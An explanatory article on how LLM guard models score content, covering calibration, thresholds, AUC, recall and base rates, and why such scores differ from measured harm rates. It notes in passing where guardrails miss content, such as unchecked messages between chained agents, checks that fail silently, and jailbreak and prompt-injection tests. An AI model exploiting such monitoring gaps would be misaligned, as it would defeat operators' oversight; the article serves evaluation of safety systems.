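# Guardrail scores and measured safety rates: why they differ and how to report them

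## What guardrail models output and what a safety rate measures

In software built on a large language model (a system trained to produce text, such as the one behind a chatbot), a guardrail is a component outside the main model that checks prompts, responses or actions and can block them. Many guardrails are trained classifiers, often smaller language models, and are called guard models. Developers usually test a guard model on a fixed set of examples and summarize the result as a single score between 0 and 1. That score describes how the classifier handled those examples. Inferring a safety rate from it, meaning how often a particular harm occurs when a particular system runs, takes several steps, each with its own assumptions. The two are easy to confuse, especially when the score has the word "safety" in its name.

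### Where guardrails sit

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers of agents (programs in which a language model acts through software tools), places automatic checks at three points. An input guardrail checks the user's request before the main model runs. An output guardrail checks the final answer before it leaves the system. A tool guardrail checks a call to an outside function, such as one that cancels an order. In OpenAI's software kit, a tool guardrail can run before the tool executes and again on its output. For sensitive actions, the guide adds a pause in which a person approves or rejects the step.

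A guardrail's coverage depends on where it runs. When several agents work in a chain, OpenAI's input guardrails run only for the first agent, and its output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a support assistant hands a refund to a second agent, the refund could therefore go through without either guardrail checking the message between the two agents. For this reason, OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. A test that sends prompts directly to the guard model does not show whether the guardrails run where they are needed.

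### What they return

Guardrails differ considerably in what they output. *Taxonomy*, a page in the documentation of Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, lists six forms: a single verdict (flagged or not), separate verdicts or scores for several categories, one category from a fixed list, a numerical risk score, a grade against a rubric, and marked stretches of text. Some guard models produce no score. *WildGuard*, a page in the same documentation, describes an Allen Institute for AI model of that name that outputs three yes-or-no labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text against a policy written by the developer, ends its output with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", and any-guardrail leaves the score field empty (*gpt-oss-safeguard*).

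Researchers who want a score from this kind of model have to extract one. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes the values the model assigns to the competing label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescales them to sum to one. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of the first token the guard model generates.

OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag and, for each category of harm, a true-or-false value and a score from 0 to 1. OpenAI describes the scores as the model's confidence. Mozilla.ai, in *OpenAI moderation*, makes the stronger claim that they are calibrated probabilities, which would mean that 80% of items scored 0.8 are harmful. OpenAI asks developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that a refusal can trigger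 a flag if it discusses harmful content, so even a correct count of flagged responses may include harmless ones.

A missing flag also does not always mean that the guard model found nothing. In OpenAI's guardrails library, a check that fails to run, for example because the configuration names a model that does not exist, reports "not triggered" by default. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for WildGuard, by contrast, treats an unreadable verdict as unsafe. In Pydantic's agent software, a guard function should return true to allow content. Pydantic warns that a function returning the label "unsafe" lets the content through, because Python counts any non-empty text as true. A log of unflagged items may therefore include items that the guard model never judged, or judged harmful but that were let through, as well as items it judged harmless.

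### "Guardrail safety 0.94"

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a customer-support assistant, and its team most wants to prevent the assistant from disclosing one customer's personal data to someone else. A guardrail reads every prompt in the live product. For testing, the team replaces that guardrail with a small scoring model that is faster and cheaper. They run this model on 500 saved prompts and report "guardrail safety 0.94".

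The small model is a stand-in, a model or stub that replaces the live product's guardrail in tests. The run is an offline evaluation, a test on saved or constructed cases away from live traffic and the full system. Both are common practice, and current tools make them easy. Every guardrail in Mozilla.ai's library returns its result in the same format, so developers can swap guardrails without changing their code, as *Types* explains. Weights & Biases' *Scorers as guardrails* shows developers how to use one scorer for both offline experiments and blocking in production. But a results page can look exactly the same whichever model produced the results.

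The label "guardrail safety" does not determine what the team computed. There are at least four candidates.

The 0.94 figure could be based on a mean score. In statistics, a regression model predicts a numeric value; Saylor Academy gives the example of a weather model that predicts millimetres of rain. A guard model fitted to predict how harmful people would rate a prompt, from 0 to 1, is also a regression model, and its output is a regression score in this sense. If high scores mean harm, a "safety" of 0.94 would be one minus an average harm score of 0.06. Suppose that 100 of the 500 prompts are attempts to get at another customer's data and 400 are harmless. An average of 0.06 over 500 prompts totals 30 points, so the 100 harmful prompts scored at most 0.30 each on average. A perfect model would give every harmful prompt a 1 and every harmless one a 0, which would produce a "safety" of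 only 0.80. Under this interpretation, the figure is higher than 0.80 because the detector scored the harmful prompts too low.

The number could be an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* explains it similarly. With 100 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, there are 40,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.94 means that 37,600 of them are in the right order, counting each tie as half a pair. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 for a safety classifier on a held-out test set. AUC measures how well the scores rank prompts, so it does not depend on the threshold, which is the score at or above which the system blocks an item. A team could set the threshold so high that the guardrail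 blocks nothing, and its AUC would still be 0.94.

It could be a recall. Suppose the team does fix a threshold and compares the stand-in's verdicts with its own labels:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 94 | 20 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 380 | 386 |
| All | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Recall, also known as sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 94 of 100, or 0.94. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 20 of 400, or 0.05. Specificity is one minus this rate, or 0.95. Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 100 of 500, or 20%. The team chose this prevalence when it assembled the test set, and it may differ from the prevalence in live traffic. Published comparisons also often report precision and F1. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here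 94 of 114, or about 0.82. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 0.88 in this table. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, uses an average F1 as the headline number in its comparison of guardrails.

A "safety" figure is perhaps most likely to mean recall. *DreamGuard* (2026), on guardrails for agents, defines its "Safety Rate" as the share of unsafe runs in which the guardrail intervenes at least once, which is recall. Recall alone is easy to maximise. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) shows this with a two-line function that blocks every prompt and so scores 100% on any test set made up only of dangerous ones. The false-positive rate reveals this overblocking, but, like recall, it depends on both the classifier and the test set. Mozilla.ai measured WildGuard's false-positive rate at 1.2% on the XSTest prompts and 78.9%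 on the OR-Bench prompts.

Finally, 0.94 could be agreement with the last release. In software engineering, a regression occurs when a change breaks something that used to work. A regression test re-runs a fixed set of cases after each change and compares the results with the earlier ones. The outcome can also be called a regression score, though it is unrelated to regression in the sense of predicting numbers. If the new stand-in gave the same verdict as the old one on 470 of the 500 prompts, agreement is 0.94. This doesn't show whether the new release is more accurate, because the 30 changed verdicts could all be corrections or all be new mistakes, and two releases that both flag nothing would agree perfectly.

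Teams also run regression tests against labels or written checks, which is more informative. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets the expected pass rate for a regression suite at nearly 100%, because the suite holds tasks the agent could already do. By that standard, 0.94 would be a reason to look for a fault. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends turning each production incident into a test that stays in the suite. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail whose updates depend on F1 for the newest kind of case and on the largest drop in F1 for any earlier kind. A check like that can stop a worse version from going out, but it still compares versions on cases the developers selected.

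### What a safety rate has to state

Under all four readings, nobody counted disclosures. The assistant did not need to be running, since the stand-in could score the saved prompts alone.

A measured safety property is a statement of how often a defined harmful event occurs in a named system under stated conditions, based on observing that event. The safety rate is the number in that statement. Metrology has much the same requirements for any measurement. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured" and requires a description of the thing that carries the quantity and of its state. A companion entry, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, includes counting as a form of measurement but presupposes a stated procedure and stated conditions. For the shop, a proper statement might be "In a random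 sample of 20,000 conversations from September, with the current assistant and its live guardrail switched on, reviewers who compared each transcript with the account records found three in which the assistant disclosed another customer's data." This statement specifies the event, system, conditions and method of observation, and gives a rate of 1.5 per 10,000 conversations.

Leaving out any of the four changes what the number means. For the event, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that act in a physical environment, distinguishes a bypass rate from a hazard success rate. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes, and the hazard success rate is the share in which the harmful outcome occurs. The hazard success rate is typically lower because the agent often fails to carry out an instruction that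 got through. For the system, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* contains "safety metrics" for a guard model, but these describe the model's behavior as a chatbot, a use that OpenAI advises against, rather than its performance as a guardrail.

Conditions cover who is using the system, when, and whether anyone is attacking it. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage. It lists production monitoring as the way to see real behaviour at scale, but notes that live data come without correct answers to grade against. Measuring live traffic therefore still requires a method of observation, and the choice of method can affect the result. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a reviewer who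 reads only the shop's transcripts could miss that a name and address belonged to someone else.

A low rate of harm does not show that a guardrail works. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested whether an instruction hidden in an email would spread along a chain of three agents, and separately whether a text-similarity classifier would catch it. With one of the two models tested, the instruction spread in none of 72 attempts, so there was nothing to catch and the classifier's recall on that model was undefined. The same classifier flagged 98 of 192 legitimate replies.

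### From a score to a claim about the live system

How much does a recall of 0.94 leave open? Suppose for the moment that the live guardrail has the same recall as the stand-in, and that each conversation contains at most one harmful prompt. Write *p* for the share of live conversations with such a prompt, *r* for recall, and *c* for the share of missed harmful prompts that actually lead to a disclosure. The rate of disclosures through missed prompts is then

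*p* × (1 − *r*) × *c*.

With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *c* at 10%, this comes to 6 disclosures per million conversations, and with *p* at 5% and *c* at 50%, 1,500. Recall is the same in both cases, but the rates differ by a factor of 250. The formula also omits disclosures in reply to innocent prompts, which even a perfect prompt filter would not prevent.

The inference from the stand-in's output to the live assistant therefore runs through five stages:

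1. Score. The model gives a prompt a number, say 0.81. Taking this as an 81% chance of harm requires evidence of calibration.
2. Decision. Someone picks a threshold and an action. In DataRobot's moderation software, for instance, a guard set to "report" records the result and lets the content through unchanged, so a flag need not be a block.
3. Error rates on labelled cases. Comparing decisions with labels yields the 94 of 100 and the 20 of 400. These figures bear on harm only so far as the label does, and the shop's label marks a suspicious prompt, which is a proxy for a disclosure.
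4. Estimated rate. Going from error rates to the frequency of disclosures requires the prevalence of harmful prompts, the behaviour of the assistant when one gets through, and a correction for the classifier's mistakes.
5. Claim about the live system. The estimate carries over only if the live guardrail performs as the stand-in did, on the prompts that customers and attackers send now.

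## How a guard model produces its score, and when the score is a probability

Suppose a guard model gives one of the shop's prompts a score of 0.82. Whether this means the prompt has an 82% chance of being harmful depends on how the model computed the score and how often prompts with similar scores turned out to be harmful.

### From logits to a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. Many guard models have learned to reply with a label word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The rescaling that Liu and colleagues use involves only the logits of the two label words. If *u* is the logit for "unsafe" and *s* the logit for "safe", then

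score = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)).

This is the softmax function applied to two values. With *u* = 2.0 and *s* = 0.5, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, and the score is 7.39 / 9.04, or about 0.82. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result.

Leaving out the other tokens loses some information. If the model gave "unsafe" a 4.5% chance of coming next and "safe" a 1% chance, it would most likely write something else, but the score would still be 0.82.

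The softmax turns any two numbers into positive numbers that add up to one, whether or not they match how often such prompts are harmful. Training can bring them closer to that frequency, because the usual training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the label frequencies in the data. But a large model can also reduce the penalty by becoming nearly certain about every training example, and that certainty may not be justified on new examples.

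The scores also depend on things that have no bearing on harm. Liu and colleagues gave guard models a prompt consisting of a single space. Meta's Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5%, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave it 29.4%, which amounts to a harm score of about 0.71. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) attached the same harmless response first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and had guard models score the response. Across 250 such pairs, switching to the unsafe prompt raised the probability of "unsafe" by an average of 0.39 for Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and 0.14 for Llama Guard 4.

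### Scores fitted to people's ratings

In guard models fitted to human ratings, a final layer called a regression head outputs the score directly. With the usual squared-error penalty, the best prediction for an item is its average rating. Suppose ten annotators rate two messages from 0 to 1. All ten give the first message 0.3 because they find it mildly rude. Three give the second message a 1 and seven give it a 0 because they disagree about whether it is a threat. A perfectly fitted model outputs 0.3 for both. The first score is a degree of severity. Only the second can be read as a probability, namely the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would see a threat.

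A score's meaning depends on the quality being rated. For example, Perspective API is a Google service that scores online comments. Its guide *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* explains that the models score a text's perceived impact on a conversation, and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave. The service has described its scores as probabilities, where the event is a reader perceiving the comment as toxic. A polite request for another customer's address could therefore score close to zero despite the privacy risk.

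Other providers differ on whether their ratings express severity or probability. In AWS's *Score definitions*, content filters return a "severity score" from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2, that represents how closely the content matches the definition of a check, so a score of 0.8 is not an 80% probability. In a Google reference page for its Gemini models, the rating runs from "negligible" to "high" and gives the probability that content is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Google Cloud's *Interface SafetyRating (1.0.0)* lists a probability score and a severity score as separate fields.

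### Calibration and its usual measure

Checking whether scores are calibrated, meaning that they agree with observed frequencies, requires items with known labels. Because few items share exactly the same score, researchers group them into bins. The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, each verdict has a confidence, which is the probability the model gave to the label it chose. A harm score of 0.1 is thus a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.9. The formula is

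ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*a* − *c*|,

where the sum runs over the bins, *n* is the number of items in a bin, *N* is the total number of items, *a* is the share of verdicts in the bin that are correct, and *c* is their average confidence.

Suppose the shop's team labels 200 prompts from live traffic and gets these results:

| Confidence | Prompts | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
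|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 40 | 0.80 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 140 | 0.98 | 119 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

The ECE is 12.6%. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the guard model was 98% confident on average but right only 85% of the time.

A low ECE doesn't make a guard model useful. If 20% of prompts are harmful and the model gives every prompt a score of 0.2, its ECE is zero, but it can't tell harmful prompts from safe ones. This version of ECE can also hide errors in the harm score, because it pools "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. For example, a model might give 50 "unsafe" and 50 "safe" verdicts, all with confidence 0.9. If 40 of the "unsafe" verdicts and all of the "safe" ones are correct, accuracy is 90% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. Yet the prompts scored 0.9 for harm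 were harmful only 80% of the time, and those scored 0.1 were never harmful.

### Why a mean score of 0.06 is not a 6% rate of harm

A guard model's mean score equals the rate of harmful items if the score is calibrated for exactly the items being averaged. The share of harmful items at each score then equals that score, so the overall share equals the mean. Without calibration, the same mean can occur with very different rates.

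Suppose a guard model scores 1,000 responses from the shop's assistant, giving 950 of them 0.01 and 50 of them 1. The mean is about 0.06. If reviewers find that 10 of the 50 high-scoring responses are harmful and none of the others are, the true rate of harmful responses is 1%. If they find that all 50 are harmful, along with another 50 that scored 0.01, the rate is 10%. If the score measures severity, a mean of 0.06 could come from 1,000 slightly brusque replies, none of them harmful.

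If the shop's 0.94 came from a mean harm score of 0.06, the scores were not calibrated on the saved set, where 20% of the prompts were harmful. The scores were also for prompts, so even if they had been calibrated, their mean would have estimated the share of harmful prompts, not how often the assistant's responses were harmful.

### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public datasets in 2024. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The researchers consider an ECE above 10% poor. ECE also varied widely across datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On one test set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, and the researchers conclude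 that guard models tend to be overconfident.

A separate test used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On these, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Both can be high because F1 depends only on the verdicts, while ECE also depends on the confidence behind them. ECE alone doesn't show whether that confidence was too high or too low, but overconfidence can't account for all of the error here. At that F1, at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If the paper applied its own formula here, at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied.

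Lek and colleagues provide figures for newer guard models. They compared 12 existing models with their own LLaDA-Guard on seven datasets. Some of their results are below, with ECE in percent:

| Guard model | Average ECE | Lowest on one dataset | Highest on one dataset | Average log loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 1.9 | 16.0 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.5 | 26.6 | 0.47 |
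| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 2.1 | 23.8 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 3.4 | 27.1 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 3.2 | 26.9 | 0.48 |

Newer models were not better calibrated than older ones in this comparison. Llama Guard 4 had a higher average ECE than Llama Guard 3, and Qwen3Guard had the highest of the five models, even though it ranked unsafe items best on average. The paper's own model had the lowest average ECE but was not best on every dataset. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its ECE was 16.0%, compared with 7.1% for Llama Guard 3.

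Log loss, the last column, is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Confident mistakes increase it sharply. A wrong verdict has a loss of 0.92 at 60% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard have similar ECEs, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high, which suggests that it made more of its errors with near-certainty. Those errors are the most troublesome for a team that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers, because no reviewer would see them.

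The two papers used different mixes of datasets, so the lower averages in 2026 don't show progress since 2024. The papers also report different results for the same guard model on the same dataset. WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts to a chatbot, is 19.8% in the earlier paper and 8.0% in the later one. Differences in data preparation or in the calculation could explain the gap, so ECE figures are best compared within a paper.

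### Correcting the scores

The simplest fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a number *T* before applying the softmax. With *T* = 2, the logits 2.0 and 0.5 become 1.0 and 0.25, and the score falls from 0.82 to 0.68. A *T* above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5, but temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5 or changes the order of the items. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled examples.

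Those examples should resemble the traffic the guard model will run on. Liu and colleagues lacked a separate set for each dataset, so they fitted *T* on the XSTest prompts and used it everywhere. On prompts, the average ECE fell only slightly, from 28.5% to 26.3% for Llama Guard and from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard. On responses, it fell for most guard models but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated.

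Contextual calibration requires no labelled examples. It estimates a model's bias from its answer to an empty input, then divides that bias out. For example, if a guard model gives a blank prompt 0.75 for "safe" and 0.25 for "unsafe", and gives a real prompt 0.60 and 0.40, dividing the real prompt's scores by the blank prompt's gives 0.80 and 1.60. Rescaling these to sum to one gives a harm score of 0.67. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can reverse a verdict. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guard models. It raised the average for WildGuard from 14.4% to 24.1%, and for MD-Judge on responses from 11.4% to 33.3%. A blank input can be a poor guide to a model's bias on long conversations. Liu and colleagues also tried estimating the bias from a batch of unlabelled inputs, but this did worse than the blank input on prompts for five of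 the six models. They conclude that no single method solves the problem.

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) define the score as a probability from the start, rather than adjusting a classifier's score afterwards. It is the probability that the assistant, having written the first few tokens of a reply, will go on to produce an unsafe response. To estimate it, they let the assistant continue from the same point 16 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and use a judge model to grade each full response. If 4 of the 16 are graded unsafe, the training target is 0.25. ProbGuard learns to predict that target from the user's prompt and the probabilities the assistant gave to its candidate tokens at each step so far.

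This definition removes much of the ambiguity about what the score means, and the reported errors are small. With Qwen3-8B as the assistant and prompts from the PKU dataset, ProbGuard's ECE after ten tokens was 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the strongest competitor, a version of Qwen3Guard that monitors text as it appears. According to the abstract, ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine combinations of assistant and dataset, but the results table contains one exception, where ShieldHead had an ECE of 9.4% and ProbGuard 9.9%.

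The comparison favours ProbGuard, however, because most of the competitors were built to classify text rather than to forecast how an unfinished reply will end. The ECE measures agreement with the estimates from the 16 continuations, so it doesn't check the risk estimates against human judgment. Sixteen samples give a coarse estimate, with a standard error of about 0.11 if the true probability is 0.25. The judge also makes mistakes, and on a set with existing labels it marked 5.8% of safe responses as unsafe. If that rate held for an assistant that never produced anything unsafe, the average target would be about 0.06, and a ProbGuard model that predicted its targets perfectly would report a mean risk of about 6% when the true rate was zero.

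### The population and the label

A score is calibrated for a particular population and label, and it can lose calibration when either changes. If a score is calibrated on a set in which half the prompts are harmful, a score of 0.82 means that the odds of harm (the probability that a prompt is harmful divided by the probability that it is not) are about 4.5 to 1. Those odds come entirely from the content of the prompt, because the odds before reading it are even. In a population where 20% of prompts are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4.5 gives about 1.1 to 1, or a 53% chance of harm. Where 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the same calculation gives about 0.45%.

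LLaDA-Guard's score depends explicitly on this assumption. The model estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, and Lek and colleagues convert the ratio into a probability by assuming that the two labels are equally common. A user who knows the live prevalence can correct for it as above, provided that the harmful and harmless prompts in live traffic each resemble their counterparts in the test data. Correcting for prevalence is not enough when new kinds of attack appear, because they break that condition.

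For a guard model that reads responses, the population also depends on the assistant that writes them. Liu and colleagues split responses to jailbreaks by the model that produced them. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Replacing the shop's assistant could therefore make its guardrail poorly calibrated, even if the guardrail stays the same.

The label used for calibration matters just as much. Suppose that of 100 prompts scored 0.8, reviewers mark 80 as suspicious and the assistant discloses another customer's data in reply to two. The score is perfectly calibrated for suspicion, but it is 40 times too high as a probability of disclosure. No calibration method can correct this without data on disclosures.

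### What OpenAI and Perspective say about their scores

OpenAI has changed its position on reading moderation scores as probabilities. Its earlier documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, said the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI released a new model in September 2024, and its forum announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, describes the new scores as designed to represent the probability that content violates the relevant policies. It adds that developers' thresholds should work very similarly with later models. The launch post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, claims only that the scores represent this probability more accurately than before.

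The current guide uses the word "confidence" again and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the underlying model. This warning weakens the earlier assurance about thresholds. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the model ranks items in each category, on a scale where 1 is perfect, with results from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Halving every score would leave these figures unchanged, so they are not evidence that the scores are calibrated.

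Even if each category score were a calibrated probability, a single number derived from them might not be. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI moderation* wrapper uses the highest category score as the score for the whole item. If an item has a 30% chance of being harassment and a 30% chance of being violent, the wrapper reports 0.3, but the chance that the item is at least one of these lies between 30% and 60%, depending on how often the two occur together. We also can't infer what a score means from whether OpenAI flags the item. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user describes an image flagged for violence at a score of 0.35, so the cut-off for a flag need not be 0.5.

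Perspective's claim that its scores are probabilities will soon matter mainly for interpreting old results. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and its operators will not help users migrate. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise Perspective for updating its model without version numbers, which makes it hard to know which model produced a published score. A website that hides comments scored above 0.8 can't apply the same cut-off to a replacement service without checking it. Its moderators would have to label a sample of the site's own comments and see what share of those the new service scores near 0.8 they labelled toxic.

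## Turning scores into blocking decisions: thresholds and base rates

Even a well-calibrated score needs a threshold before it can be used to block messages. Applying the threshold to a set of scored messages gives four counts: harmful messages caught, harmful messages missed, harmless messages blocked and harmless messages delivered. Recall, precision, F1 and accuracy are calculated from these counts. These metrics change when the threshold moves, and some also change with the share of messages that are harmful.

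### One guard model at four thresholds

The shop's stand-in caught 94 of 100 harmful prompts and flagged 20 of 400 harmless ones. If its threshold was 0.5, the same 500 scores might give these results at other thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 98 | 80 | 98% | 20% | 55% | 0.71 | 83.6% |
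| 0.5 | 94 | 20 | 94% | 5% | 82% | 0.88 | 94.8% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 4 | 85% | 1% | 96% | 0.90 | 96.2% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 100% | 0.75 | 92.0% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Recall depends only on the harmful prompts, and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones. Precision, F1 and accuracy are calculated from both groups, so they also depend on how many prompts of each kind the team put in the test.

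The table has a single AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Joining the table's points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.98. A live guardrail runs at one point on the curve, called its operating point.

Many developers use a threshold of 0.5 by convention, but F1 in this example is higher at 0.7. The best threshold can also be much lower than 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, found that F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at around 0.1. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), the best threshold for one type of small classifier was 0.33 on one dataset and 0.49 on another. The researchers chose those thresholds on separate validation data. Choosing the best threshold on the test items would make F1 look better than it is likely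 to be on new items.

Comparing models at the same threshold can be unfair because scores from different models mean different things. *Llama Guard* (2023) compared several services with every threshold set to 0.5. OpenAI's moderation service at the time had a precision of 0.874, close to Llama Guard's 0.880, but its scores reached 0.5 on only a quarter of the harmful prompts, giving it a recall of 0.250 and an F1 of 0.389. A lower threshold might have caught many more of them, but the results at 0.5 don't show how many false alarms it would have caused.

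F1 gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, which may not suit the product. If the scores are calibrated for live traffic, a team can derive a threshold from the costs. Let *M* be the cost of delivering a harmful message and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking a message with probability *s* of being harmful is worthwhile when *s* × *M* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *B*, so the threshold is

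*B* / (*B* + *M*).

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for calibrated scores is 0.02. With uncalibrated scores, the team has to find the threshold by counting both kinds of error on labelled traffic.

### What a high AUC can hide

Prompt Guard is a family of small Meta classifiers that detect attempts to override a model's instructions. Meta's model card *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* compares this model with the first version on English prompts. The AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, but recall rose from 21.2% to 97.5% with the threshold set so that each model flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

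AUC averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% accounts for one-hundredth of it. A guardrail could miss most attacks in that range and lose at most 0.01 of AUC, yet many products need to operate there. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate because thresholds at that rate have little effect on ordinary users. *Granite Guardian* (2024) also warns that AUC can mislead when an application needs few false alarms.

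Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more informative, but it still depends on the test set. Meta's figures come from a private benchmark. On prompts about finance, medicine and law, *ExpGuard* (2026) measured 35.5% recall for Llama Guard 3 at a 1% false-positive rate, with recall ranging from 21.4% for medical prompts to 48.3% for financial ones.

An old threshold can stop working even when AUC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the main model without changing the probe or threshold. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed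 by more than 0.0058. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and AUC stay the same, but many harmless prompts can cross the threshold. In the first group of nine comparisons, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target without new labels.

### A worked example with 100,000 messages

Suppose a guardrail checks 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 2%.

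| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Delivered | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 90 / 2,088, or 4.3%, so about 22 of every 23 blocked messages are harmless. Accuracy is 97,992 / 100,000, or 98.0%. Of the delivered messages, 10 in 97,912 are harmful, or about 0.01%.

A team could describe this guardrail as "98% safe", since its accuracy and specificity are both 98.0%, but that could make it seem much worse or much better than it is. Many readers would take the figure to mean that 98% of delivered messages are harmless, which would imply that nearly 2,000 harmful messages got through, almost 200 times the actual number. Others would take it to mean that the guardrail stops 98% of harmful messages, which would imply that it missed 2, when it actually missed 10.

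Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here. Switching the guardrail off would deliver all 100 harmful messages, yet accuracy would rise to 99.9% because the false alarms would disappear. The guardrail blocks about 22 harmless messages for each harmful one it catches, so it is worth running only if delivering a harmful message does more than about 22 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

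The share of blocked messages is also a poor estimate of the share that are harmful. The guardrail blocked 2.1% of messages when only 0.1% were harmful. Correcting the estimate requires the guardrail's false positive and false negative rates.

### Why a test needs harmless prompts

On a test set of only harmful prompts, Red Hat's function that blocks everything scores 100% on recall, precision, F1 and accuracy, because there are no harmless prompts to block by mistake. Its false-positive rate and AUC are undefined for the same reason. On the 100,000 messages above, the same function would block all 100 harmful messages and all 99,900 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 0.1%.

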